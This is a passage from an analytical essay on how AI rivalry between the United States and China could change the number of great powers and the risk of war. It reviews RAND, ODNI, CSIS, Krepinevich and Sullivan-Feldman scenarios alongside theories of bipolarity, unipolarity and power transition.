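China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and strategists of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) use the term "intelligentization" for the change from forces built around networks to forces built around AI. Anthropic reports that they see this change as the way to catch up with the American military and then overtake it. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania found that some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow. Such writing is better evidence of what officers discuss than of what they have built or what the leadership has approved.

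### What China would have to defend

How much rivals could gain from sabotage or theft would depend on the kind of lead China had. In "China's AI+ World", its strength would be spread over factories, vehicles and foreign customers. No single data centre would be worth destroying, so the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would be weak. Nobody would need to steal open models, because anyone can download their weights. In "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", China would have frontier data centres and advanced chip plants to guard, as America would in "The New '90s". Anthropic notes that Chinese companies already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, which would make theft worthwhile again.

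A Chinese-led order would also give China more to protect overseas. Anthropic pictures Huawei and Alibaba data centres across Africa, Asia and Latin America. Like the ports, mines and shipping lanes that supply China, these would lie far from most Chinese forces. Beijing could rely on host governments to protect them, or build the long-range navy and overseas bases that it has mostly done without. Uncrewed ships and aircraft would make the second option cheaper, so success abroad would give China a reason to buy more military AI.

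China would have less reason than before to start a war, since waiting would improve its position. Taiwan is the likely exception. If China could make its own advanced chips, a blockade of Taiwan would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, which would weaken one of the current restraints on Beijing.

### The United States as the weaker party

If China developed AGI first, the United States would probably begin by trying to copy it. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI in that case. It also wants officials to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, whether Washington should act to block a Chinese AGI project, at what point, and by what means.

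Intervention could mean sabotage or bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports Stokes's argument that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that hacking might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He adds that conventional bombs can destroy data centres. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his view that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *"Utterly Reckless"*, presented the proposal as a push from technological competition towards "hot war", and objected that a hypothetical technology had become a pretext for attacking civilian infrastructure. Guancha's article shows how a Chinese government could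 explain retaliation to its own people, though not how Beijing would respond.

Retaliation would also be easier than in the American-led case. If Chinese hackers had the access that Anthropic imagines, they could respond to an attack on a data centre by shutting down American power or water supplies. Washington would then gain more from the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend than from sabotage.

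The United States could also rely more on its nuclear weapons. NATO did this in the Cold War, when it doubted that it could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with conventional forces. If the United States expected to lose a conventional war near Taiwan, it might threaten to use nuclear weapons first. In the simple model of deterrence, the threatened loss L would be enormous, but p would be small, because China could destroy American cities in return. The threat would be far more believable in defence of the United States, so a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American allies well before it endangered the United States.

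### Allies who doubt American protection

Japan and South Korea rely on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If Washington withdrew, as in "Authoritarian Advantage", or merely fell behind, each would have to consider whether an American president would risk a nuclear attack on Los Angeles to defend Tokyo or Seoul. A country with its own nuclear weapons avoids this problem, because its threat to retaliate for its own destruction is more credible than an ally's promise to do so.

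South Korea has reasoned this way before. After the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme, which he gave up under American pressure. That pressure worked because South Korea still needed the alliance, and the United States would lose this leverage if it had already largely left Asia. Japan is technically closer to a weapon. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, but most of it is in Britain and France, and the Japanese public has strongly opposed nuclear weapons since 1945.

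Both countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would risk sanctions by leaving it. The most dangerous period would come after they decided to build a bomb but before they had a force that could survive an attack. China or North Korea would then have a motive to attack preventively, and American protection would be least certain.

Autonomous forces avoid some of these problems. Large numbers of drones, mines and uncrewed submarines could inflict heavy losses on an invading or blockading force. They would not violate any treaty on nuclear weapons, and they could enter service a few at a time. Japan and South Korea have the electronics industries to build them. But such weapons cannot counter a nuclear threat, and an opponent with better AI might defeat them. A government that feared both invasion and nuclear blackmail might therefore want autonomous forces first, and later either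 nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly.

A Chinese-led order would offer Japan and South Korea no obvious replacement for American guarantees. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), China's State Council Information Office states that China has never provided a nuclear umbrella for other countries or stationed nuclear weapons abroad, and that it opposes extended deterrence in general. If America withdrew and China kept to this policy, the two countries could rely on China's promise never to use nuclear weapons against states without them, or arm themselves.

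### Where the two cases differ

The trailing power has a motive to strike first whether the United States or China leads, but the United States would be safer in second place than China would. SIPRI counted about 600 Chinese warheads in January 2025 and about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. Many of the American weapons are on submarines in distant oceans, where China has few ships or sensors to look for them. China's lead in AI would have to be very large before American leaders doubted their ability to retaliate, so they would have less reason to attack out of fear for survival than China's leaders would if China trailed.

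American leaders would have more cause to fear for their position, because American power depends on promises to countries thousands of kilometres away, several of them close to China. Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at the strait's narrowest point. Even a modest Chinese lead in drones and missiles could matter there, while the United States would have to move its weapons across the Pacific to benefit from the same lead. China could therefore dominate its region with a smaller advantage than it would need anywhere else.

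China would also lead with fewer allies. Its only formal mutual defence treaty is with North Korea, so it would have fewer defence commitments and less risk of being drawn into other countries' wars. But it would lack the shared bases, intelligence and chip suppliers that support American power. Some of its most likely opponents are rich neighbours with advanced armed forces, whereas the United States borders only Canada and Mexico.

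### The official Chinese view

The Chinese government rejects the premise of these scenarios. Its diplomats call for "an equal and orderly multipolar world", and the 2025 white paper promises that China "will never seek hegemony or expansion, or seek to build spheres of influence". It blames the arms race on "a certain country" that seeks absolute superiority, clearly meaning the United States.

China's State Council Information Office states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It wants humans to keep control of weapons and bear final responsibility for their use, and it wants rules made under the United Nations. The same passage commits China to developing "military intelligence" (AI for its forces) in line with global military trends and its own defence needs. China could therefore match every American advance without breaking this pledge, as long as it described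 the build-up as self-defence.

Xi Jinping used similar language about civilian AI. In his July 2026 keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he asked how the world could achieve "AI for all when the divide keeps widening". He also called for "a symphony of international cooperation", according to Oman Observer's *AI development can't be a solo performance by a single country*. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) lists open-source sharing among his first points. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, interpreted the speech as a challenge to American dominance. Both readings can be true, because open models help poorer countries while also making them less dependent on the United States and more familiar with Chinese technology.

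Some Chinese scholars are more open about the competition. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, compares the spread of cheap, open Chinese AI through the developing world to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts this with an American quest for "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass humans. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has moved from restricting China's access to key technologies to contesting control of the whole global AI ecosystem. If views like Di's prevail in Beijing, Chinese leaders have less reason to race for AGI, because they expect to win without it. They might also be slow to see why Americans find a Chinese training run threatening.

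Official statements are easiest to compare with conduct in nuclear policy. The white paper repeats China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep its forces at the minimum level that security requires. Yet *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports US intelligence that China has put long-range missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (Arms Control Association, 2025) found that Beijing explained little about why it is building up its nuclear forces.

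One explanation comes from the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), which modelled attacks on China's nuclear forces and concluded that the country's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Deterrence had worked because an attacker could not be confident of destroying every weapon. AI that finds mobile launchers, combined with American missile defences, would reduce that doubt, so China would need more missiles to preserve the same deterrent, even if its aims had not changed. But the same missiles would also help a more ambitious China keep America out of a war over Taiwan, so one cannot infer Beijing's aims from the silos alone.

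China's State Council Information Office argues that transparency about intentions matters most at present, while American governments have usually asked for numbers of weapons. Beijing also wants the five recognised nuclear powers to promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. This would make nuclear war over Taiwan less likely, but it would also remove the American threat of first use on which Japan and South Korea rely.

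### Does China seek primacy?

Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) makes the best-known case that China seeks to displace American leadership worldwide. Drawing on Communist Party texts, he argues that Beijing first worked to blunt American power, then to build its own in Asia, and turned to this global aim in about 2016. On this view, promises of restraint are part of the strategy. *What Does China Want?* (2025), by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, also relies on Chinese official sources but finds that China's aims are limited and long-standing, and mostly concern domestic stability, trade and territory it already claims.

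China's policies on AI and nuclear weapons fit a middle position better than either of these. A country preparing to replace America everywhere would probably be offering protection to other states, which China declines to do. In Asia, however, the evidence suggests that China does seek to replace America. In the white paper, it demands an end to American missile deployments and extended deterrence there. If Washington agreed, China would be the strongest power in the region by a wide margin, whether or not it wanted to be called a hegemon. That result is close to what US intelligence analysts expected in their two-decade outlook, and the world as a whole could still be multipolar.

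China's aims may also change with opportunity. Stokes finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and he thinks it might never be. A sudden Chinese breakthrough could give the leadership ambitions it does not hold now. Those who doubt that China can achieve primacy point to its shortage of chips and allies. Cheap, widely used AI might partly make up for the shortage of chips, but it would do little to persuade Japan, South Korea or India to accept Chinese leadership.

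## Scenarios of a world with several great powers

### Two equal powers

In RAND's "Cold War 2", AI removes America's economic and military advantage over China without giving China one. Pavel and colleagues assume that training AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can afford it, which is why this world has only two AI powers. Each government tries to keep chips and research from the other, but both fail and end up with roughly equivalent systems.

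The United States and China face each other around Taiwan and in the South China Sea with drones, uncrewed ships, submarines and AI-driven cyber weapons. Pavel and colleagues fear an unintended fight, partly because it is hard to tell how such systems reach their decisions. If two uncrewed ships collided, each government might be unable to explain why its own ship had turned, let alone the other's.

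Neither country slows down, and there is little room for joint work on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest more openness about how each side uses AGI, and unofficial talks between experts. In "The Corked Bottle", another of their scenarios, the United States and China cooperate only after an accident in which AI damages critical infrastructure. They sign a treaty that limits AGI development and opens their data centres to monitoring. Both then cheat, because the checks are patchy and each suspects the other, and the treaty slows the race without ending it.

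Other forecasters have imagined a calmer two-power world. *Scenarios for 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council wrote in 2021 for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes a future called "Competitive Coexistence". In it, the United States and China tire of the trade restrictions of the 2020s, restore their commerce in the 2030s, and step in to stop small conflicts from spreading. They still spy on and hack each other, but the risk of a major war is low. By contrast, Burrows, the main drafter of an earlier National Intelligence Council report, wrote for the Atlantic Council in 2016 that conflict would be "almost inevitable" if the world split into two blocs, with China and Russia on one side and the United States, Europe and Japan on the other.

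These forecasts have the same number of camps, so polarity cannot explain why they differ. "Competitive Coexistence" is peaceful because it assumes the rivals have a great deal of trade to lose. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, puts more weight on diplomacy. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that Washington could "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry closely enough to avoid war, and that this approach could survive very powerful AI. He was describing his own policy, which has not yet been tested with AI that powerful.

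### When capability spreads

"Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" starts with more AI powers than "Cold War 2", with developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all building AGI. The United States still comes out ahead because it and its allies restrict the supply of chips and data and put their own systems to use faster. The number of countries that can build AGI is therefore a poor guide to the number of great powers. Pavel and colleagues compare this future to the internet, which the United States developed and shared with allies first, gaining a leading role in governing it before the rest of the world caught up.

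The world stays peaceful in these scenarios because they assume that AGI favours neither attack nor defence, so it does not quickly upset the military balance. Wide access to AGI even makes societies in these scenarios more resilient.

In "The Wild Frontier", wide access to AGI confronts governments with so many disruptions at once that the United States and its adversaries both lose power. Export controls fail, other manufacturers learn to make advanced chips, and models spread through theft or open release. Companies, criminals and political radicals use AGI for their own ends, and the least cautious of them also train superintelligence. People give AI tasks so complicated that no human can check all its actions, and some systems malfunction badly.

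Deterrence works poorly here, because a criminal gang with a copied model may be hard to identify and have little to lose.

Pavel and colleagues compare this world to the one Americans feared in the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test seemed likely to set off a wave of others. That did not happen, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The precedent offers limited comfort, because a model can be copied without the large plants, visible to inspectors, that uranium enrichment requires. But building frontier systems is very expensive. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who found it plausible in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country. At that price, only a few companies could join the frontier, and small states and gangs would have to use older models.

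### The CSIS study and its record

Unlike Pavel and colleagues, Brannen asked which future was most likely. He led the study, *Four Scenarios for Geopolitical Order in 2025-2030*, in 2020 for CSIS, a Washington think tank, with funding from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. (His name is also on OpenAI's scenarios.) The team reviewed the literature and sorted trends by their importance and certainty. Brannen then interviewed defence and security experts, some of them Pentagon staff, and promised not to attribute their remarks. A questionnaire beforehand showed where they disagreed, so the interviews could focus on why. The most important of the uncertain trends became the two axes of a grid: the relative influence of the United States and China, and the relationship between them.

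Brannen judged a loose multipolarity more likely than a unipolar world or a new Cold War. India, Japan, Germany, France and Britain would follow increasingly independent policies, diluting the power of both the United States and China. The risk of conventional or nuclear war between states would rise as American influence fell, and would be especially high where China's influence had shrunk too. With no strong power to restrain them, Russia, Iran and North Korea would have more room to test their neighbours.

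That last finding needs some caution because the world in which both powers were weak also recovered worst from Covid-19. It is therefore impossible to separate the effect of the powers' weakness from that of a poor economy. The interviewees, as specialists in American defence, may also be inclined to see American influence as a source of peace.

The forecast period has now begun, and Brannen's record is mixed. India, Brazil and South Africa have kept their distance from both camps over Ukraine, much as one would expect in a loosely multipolar world. But he thought ties between China and Russia might have peaked, and their trade grew by more than half from 2021 to 2023. He also expected American alliances to be steadier in Europe than in Asia, but in 2025 the American president made territorial threats against Denmark, a NATO ally. He listed hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and synthetic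 biology as the leading technologies to watch, but did not list AI separately. He thought military change was more likely to be gradual than revolutionary.

Analysts also disagree about whether multipolarity has arrived. In a 2025 work for the US National Defense University, Lynch counts the United States, China and Russia as great powers, one more than Lind does. Hal Brands, in a 2026 essay in Al Majalla's *Three scenarios for a post-Trump world*, sees strong forces pushing towards two blocs, with Ukraine, Taiwan and the South China Sea on the dividing line.

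### Several blocs

According to ODNI, the National Intelligence Council based its five 2021 scenarios on three questions: how severe global problems would become, how states and other groups would engage with the world, and what states would prioritize. It did not treat the course of AI as an equally important question.

"Separate Silos" comes closest to a pure multipolar order. Trade disputes, job losses and security scares lead governments to put up barriers, and by 2040 the world has split into blocs around the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and India. In ODNI's account, the largest armed forces avoid fighting each other and concentrate on security at home. Small wars break out at the edges of the blocs over scarce resources, and states with powerful neighbours build nuclear weapons. Technological innovation withers because countries can no longer recruit talent or run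 research projects across borders. This conflicts with the common idea that more rivalry means faster progress in AI, since governments would want military AI more but find it harder to build.

ODNI's scenario "A World Adrift" is a mixed case in which China leads without dominating the world. By 2035 it has forced Taiwan into talks on unification, and no country can challenge it in Asia because Russia is its junior partner and India is still too weak. Japan and South Korea modernise their forces independently and even start nuclear weapons programmes, partly because they doubt American protection. But China does not want the burden of world leadership, and few governments want to live under its rules, so regional powers and companies gain influence elsewhere.

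ODNI's *Emerging Dynamics*, by the same analysts, expected China to seek dominance in Asia. It also expected wars between states to escalate faster and with less warning, which would put governments under pressure to delegate some decisions to machines. Leaders in a crisis might strike first so as not to lose their advanced weapons to a surprise attack. The outlook also noted that technological advantage is limited in a long war between major powers, because expensive systems run out and are hard to replace.

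The series has no official successor. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the group that wrote it. In its announcement, her office accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and said its draft for 2025 broke professional standards. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reported that Sullivan denied the series had ever been political and called the accusations offensive.

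### Three nuclear powers

Krepinevich's *Lighting the Path Ahead*, a study for the Hudson Institute, covers nuclear forces and hardly discusses AI. He assumes that Washington will have much less money to spend and that China's arsenal will catch up with the American and Russian ones, probably by the mid-2030s. Until then, he expects all three countries to stay near the limits of New START, the treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The treaty expired in February 2026, so his "World of Low Numbers" now depends on the powers restraining themselves without it.

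Six crises and turning points follow, set between 2036 and 2041. In one, China expands its arsenal to Cold War size. In another, it tries to seize Taiwan using several dozen very small nuclear weapons and devices that burn out electronics. Krepinevich worries that such weapons blur the line between conventional and nuclear war, since a government could use them without destroying a city.

The story most particular to a multipolar world is "Mobilization Race". It begins in February 2041 with a crisis between India and Pakistan:

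1. Pakistan puts its nuclear forces on alert.
2. India does the same.
3. China, Russia and the United States, none of them a party to the quarrel, begin raising their own alert levels in response.
4. Their forces differ so much in structure that the nuclear balance shifts as each one mobilises.
5. The alert drags on for weeks or months, and the race becomes what Krepinevich calls a "marathon".

Each step might look defensive to the government taking it. The third step is easy to understand, because China has to consider India's missiles, and American and Russian planners have to consider China's. AI could make these steps follow one another faster. If software could spot launchers within minutes of their leaving base, every government would learn of the alert before any diplomat had explained it.

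Krepinevich also expects the American promise to protect allies with nuclear weapons to weaken, perhaps fatally. Three powers cannot each match the other two combined, and he thinks China and Russia will have more freedom of action if each needs to plan only against the American arsenal. This would change if they became hostile to each other. Their relationship is volatile in Brannen's scenarios, and a Russia that feared China would have to divide its attention much as Washington does. Krepinevich chose scenarios that would strain American nuclear forces, so their grimness is weak evidence of how likely such crises are.

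### The technical facts that decide the order

Five months after Gabbard closed the council's forecasting group, Sullivan published his own set of scenarios with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the US government. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), sets out eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate American advances and sell them cheaply.

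| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | 1. A contest to get there first | 2. An American "unipolar AI moment" |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | 3. Proliferation to many actors | 4. A brief American lead |
| Limited AI, hard to copy | 5. A long innovation race | 6. A comfortable American lead |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | 7. A race to spread systems abroad | 8. Competition over sales, as with 5G networks |

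Even a narrow lead in AI could be decisive if AI can improve itself to the point of superintelligence, but if progress levels off, the advantage goes to the country that uses AI most widely.

How long a lead lasts depends on how easily rivals can copy it. They could steal a model's weights, find ways to train on older chips, or use distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. These methods would achieve much less if frontier performance depended on hardware, data and skilled people that rivals could not copy. Sullivan and Feldman think that chip controls would still delay a China that relied on theft or distillation, but would become essentially useless if it had a good alternative to American chips.

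China's choice determines whether anyone is close behind the leader. World Two resembles "The New '90s", and World Five resembles "Cold War 2". A world of several AI powers is most likely if copying is easy, because other countries with enough chips can soon use one country's breakthrough.

The worlds call for different military policies. In World One, Washington might need a secret crash programme like the Manhattan Project and, if it succeeded, would have to decide whether to stop others from following. In World Three, Sullivan and Feldman recommend that the United States "race defensively", matching each advance with better protection for its computer networks, infrastructure and public health. They think a deal with China would be fragile in either world, but somewhat more viable in World Three, where both governments would worry about rogue states and terrorists.

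The three answers are not independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence, so World Two could turn into World One just when the American lead mattered most. American export controls also affect how hard it is to catch up. The scheme covers only two countries. Others appear mainly as allies, partners or markets, and Sullivan and Feldman say they would have to adjust the scheme if another competitor emerged. It is much better at explaining how a second AI power might emerge than how five would behave.

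### Hedging, selling and copying

A middle-sized state gains by not committing to any one power when several compete for its favour. ODNI expected countries such as Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia to play the major powers off against each other, and many others to prefer loose partnerships that let them trade with one power and look to another for protection. A former chair of the National Intelligence Council, writing for the consultancy SMA, thought the most likely future was loose "clubs" around America and China, with members joining and leaving.

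A country can hedge in AI by controlling something that everyone needs. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, a speaker advised European leaders to give up the "pipe dream" of total independence and build on companies like ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Such a choke point cannot stop an invasion, but it makes a country harder to coerce.

When alliances shift, states have more reason to build their own weapons, since their allies may leave. Sharing military software also becomes riskier, because the models and data could reach a rival after the next realignment. But allies that held back their best systems would find it harder to fight together, so they would deter less as a group than one would expect from their combined forces.

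Great powers sell AI to win other countries' support. ODNI expected China to gain data and leverage from its exports of surveillance technology. Sullivan and Feldman fear that Chinese models abroad could leak information and monitor communications, and buyers have reason to ask whether American models could do the same. A seller with competitors has less reason to refuse a customer, who can buy elsewhere. A sale to one country may also alarm its neighbour, which then seeks its own supplier. As a result, military AI could spread faster than the great powers would like.

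When AI systems are easy to copy, states also have a reason to let others develop them first. An imitator saves the cost of research and learns from the pioneer's accidents. Sullivan and Feldman expect investors to put less money into frontier models if rivals can quickly reproduce the results. But a state that waits is vulnerable until it catches up, so imitation is riskier in a crisis than in a calm period.

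States face the same temptation when they try to contain a dangerous power. Suppose that containment would cost $10 billion and that each of three neighbours would gain a benefit worth $6 billion. Together they would gain $18 billion, but none will pay $10 billion to gain $6 billion, and each hopes that the other two will pay. Political scientists call this buck-passing. Cheap autonomous weapons could weaken the temptation. If they cut the cost of containment to $5 billion, any one of the neighbours would gain by paying for it alone.

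### What the scenarios assume

The last column of the table gives the conclusion about stability for each scenario, and the column before it gives the assumption that contributes most to that conclusion.

| Scenario | Who has advanced AI | Attack or defence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New '90s | United States | AI favours attack | Stable while rivals are too weak to resist |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China uses it best | Not stated | America withdraws without a war |
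| Mushroom Cloud Computing | United States ahead | Not stated; China fears permanent inferiority | China may use force |
| Multilateral Coalition | Several countries, allies ahead | Neither | Stable |
| Cold War 2 | United States and China | Not stated; autonomous forces may clash by accident | Precarious |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states and groups | Not stated; attackers do well | Chaotic |
| OpenAI's four futures | United States or China ahead | Not considered | Not considered |
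| Brannen's loose multipolarity | Not specified | Military technology changes gradually | War risk rises as American influence falls |
| Competitive Coexistence | United States and China | Not stated; trade makes war costly | Major war unlikely |
| Separate Silos | Several blocs | Not stated; innovation slows | Small wars, more nuclear states |
| Krepinevich's three powers | AI plays little part | Small nuclear weapons make first use easier | Crises are dangerous |
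| Sullivan and Feldman's World Three | United States and China, then others | Threats spread fast; defences must keep up | Depends on resilience |

Pavel and colleagues state a balance between attack and defence for only two of their futures, and in both, reversing that balance would reverse the verdict even if the number of actors stayed the same. If AGI favoured attack in "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", developers in four parts of the world would have the means to cripple one another's networks, and the spread of AGI that had made societies resilient would instead give them more attackers to worry about. If AGI favoured defence in "The Wild Frontier", every hospital and power company could afford excellent protection, and a gang with a stolen model would be only a nuisance.

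The scenarios that don't specify the balance of power rely on another assumption to explain peace. Trade keeps the peace in "Competitive Coexistence", and a preoccupation with security at home does so in "Separate Silos". A reader who doubts one of these assumptions has little reason to accept that scenario's conclusion.

AI could favour attackers in some areas and defenders in others. It could help attackers in cyberspace, as in "The New '90s". Cheap drones and mines could help defend Taiwan by sinking an invasion fleet, while better sensors might help an attacker find missile submarines. All three could happen at once, which would strengthen conventional deterrence across the Taiwan Strait but weaken nuclear deterrence.

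## Theories of how the number of great powers affects war

In most of the scenarios, peace or war follows from assumptions about technology, trade and what each government wants. Older theories start with the number of great powers. That number affects which rivals a government has to watch, whether it can find a strong ally, and whether resisting the strongest state looks worthwhile.

Theorists disagree about which number of great powers is safest, partly because they mean different things by stability. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), Deutsch and Singer call a system stable if it keeps its basic character, no state comes to dominate, most members survive and large wars do not break out. By that definition, American or Chinese dominance would be unstable even if it were peaceful. Kenneth Waltz, their main opponent, at first defined stability as both durability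 and peace. Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that Waltz later dropped peace from the definition and called combining the two a mistake. When Waltz wrote in 1979 that a two-power system is stable, he meant only that it tends to last.

### Two powers or many

Deutsch and Singer expected war to become less likely as a system moved from two great powers towards many, partly because the powers would have more varied relationships. Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship and five have ten. With only two powers, every dispute sets the same camps against each other, but among five, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on another, and powers outside a dispute can mediate.

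Deutsch and Singer's other reason is that governments have limited attention. Suppose an arms race needs at least 30 percent of the attention a government gives to other powers. Among four equal powers, each rival gets a third, which is enough for a race. Among five, each gets only a quarter, so no pair can keep a race going. Deutsch and Singer thought multipolar systems eventually end as powers drop out, but they considered tight two-power systems more dangerous in both the short and the long run.

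AI weakens the argument that a multipolar world is calmer because each state must divide its attention among several rivals. Software that sifts satellite images and intercepted messages could let an intelligence agency watch four rivals almost as closely as one. Presidents would still have limited time and governments limited money, so only part of the calming effect would be lost.

Waltz thought inattention was dangerous because it leads to miscalculation. In a two-power world, each government knows who its main rival is and relies on its own strength more than on allies. It can therefore discipline those allies, as the United States did when it made Britain and France give up the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz (2000) later wrote that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that the strength of coalitions is hard to estimate. Five AI powers would each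 have to judge four rivals' systems and guess who would share models with whom in a war.

For military AI, Waltz's argument predicts that two powers will race and copy each other closely. *Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the United States and China both want autonomous weapons, faster command and software that combines data from many sensors, although they organise the work differently. The typical mistake of two powers is to overreact. Johnson expected Washington to treat even small Chinese advances in civilian AI as a threat to national security, because it feared losing its first-mover advantage. He also expected AI to narrow the gap between the leading military powers and, to a lesser extent, between them and smaller advanced states. A two-power race could therefore help produce a world with more powers.

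*Bipolarity and War* (Wayman, 1984) partly supports both sides by separating the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. In the Second World War several great powers fought in two camps, while by the early 1970s Europe still had two superpowers but looser camps. Wayman argued that having only two great powers keeps wars small, because neither needs its allies badly enough to follow them into a fight, whereas in 1914 Germany had one European ally and gave it a "blank cheque". He also argued that tight camps make war more likely because they leave nobody in the middle. His data supported both claims for the twentieth century, but only the first for the nineteenth.

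*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that three-power systems are more prone to devastating wars than systems with two powers or many. In such a system, as in Krepinevich's scenarios, no power can match the other two combined, and there is no fourth power to restore the balance. If China shared its best targeting software with Russia, American planners would face this problem much sooner than if China and Russia had to build a joint fleet.

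### One great power

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argues that a world with one great power is durable and peaceful. The leader is so far ahead that no other state can hope to defeat it in a war or a long rivalry, so none competes for its position. The leader also has the means and the motive to maintain alliances that calm local disputes. Weaker states side with it because they would lose too much by resisting. In such a world, no state would race the leader in military AI. Other states would buy its systems or imitate them for local use, much as they do in "The New '90s".

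Monteiro accepts that this rules out a war between great powers, but not other wars. He divides the remaining states into major powers, which can deter even the leader, and minor powers, which cannot. Every nuclear-armed state is a major power in this sense, including North Korea. Major powers can afford to go along with the leader because their survival is safe. Some minor powers cannot, and Monteiro traces how they end up at war:

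1. The leader supports allies in a region, and some of those allies' neighbours have old quarrels with them.
2. These neighbours cannot find a great power to protect them, because the only one is on the other side.
3. They strengthen their conventional defences, look for asymmetric weapons and often seek nuclear ones.
4. The leader tells them to stop, since it could never again coerce a nuclear-armed opponent.
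5. Giving in would leave them exposed, so they refuse, and the leader attacks before the weapons are ready.

War can also start when a minor power tests how much the leading power will tolerate, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. After Iraq's defeat, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. The American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 also fits his account, although Israel had started that war.

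AI would change what states buy to resist the leading power. Drones, hacking tools and open models cost far less than a nuclear programme and do not need an enrichment plant, which the leading power could bomb. But they are also less frightening, so a state that feared for its survival would probably still want nuclear weapons.

The danger described in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" is, in Monteiro's terms, that American AI could turn China from a major power into a minor one. China would then have the same reasons to resist as Iraq or Iran, but it would also have nuclear weapons that it might still be able to use.

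The leader's strategy also affects which wars occur. A leader that defends or expands its position fights minor powers, while one that withdraws leaves others free to fight each other. Monteiro notes that India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, while the United States was busy in Kosovo. In an exchange published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Wohlforth conceded that his original argument was incomplete on this point. A leader's strength keeps other major powers at peace only if the leader also chooses to provide security in their regions. Outside Asia, a dominant China that kept refusing to protect other countries would resemble Monteiro's withdrawn leader. That might mean few wars against China and more between regional powers.

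Both theories assume that the leader cannot control everyone else. Maurizio Tinnirello, in a 2019 chapter on AI and global hegemony, worked from offensive realism, the theory that states seek as much power as they can because they can never be sure of one another's intentions. Offensive realism usually holds that oceans and nuclear weapons prevent any state from controlling the whole world. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello for the possibility that superintelligence would remove this limit and replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy. Every state able to race would then have a reason to do so, and those about to lose would have a reason to strike. This prediction depends on how complete the winner's advantage would be. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

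### Rising and declining powers

Power-transition theory explains war by changes in rank more than by the number of powers. A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that industrial growth lets some states catch up with the leader, and that war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing rules approaches the leader in strength. Robert Gilpin added in *War and Change in World Politics* that leadership becomes more expensive over time while the leader's advantages spread to others, so its commitments outgrow its means.

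The theory is less clear about which side attacks. Organski expected the challenger to fight for better rules, but a state growing faster than its rival usually gains by waiting. Gilpin argued that the declining leader has the stronger motive for a preventive attack. If China were overtaking the United States in AI, China would be the more likely attacker under Organski's version and the United States under Gilpin's.

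AI could also speed up the transition. Organski wrote about factories and populations, which grow over decades and can be counted by other governments. A lead in AI might change hands within months, leaving little time to renegotiate rules or reassure anyone. The lead might also change back, and a government that expected this would have less reason to go to war over it.

*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) takes a more optimistic view of the United States and China. It notes that the latest transition, the end of the Cold War, was fairly peaceful, and that nuclear weapons make a direct war far more destructive than in earlier centuries. It does not rule out a large war over Taiwan. The end of the Cold War is also an imperfect precedent, because the Soviet Union gave up without having overtaken the United States.

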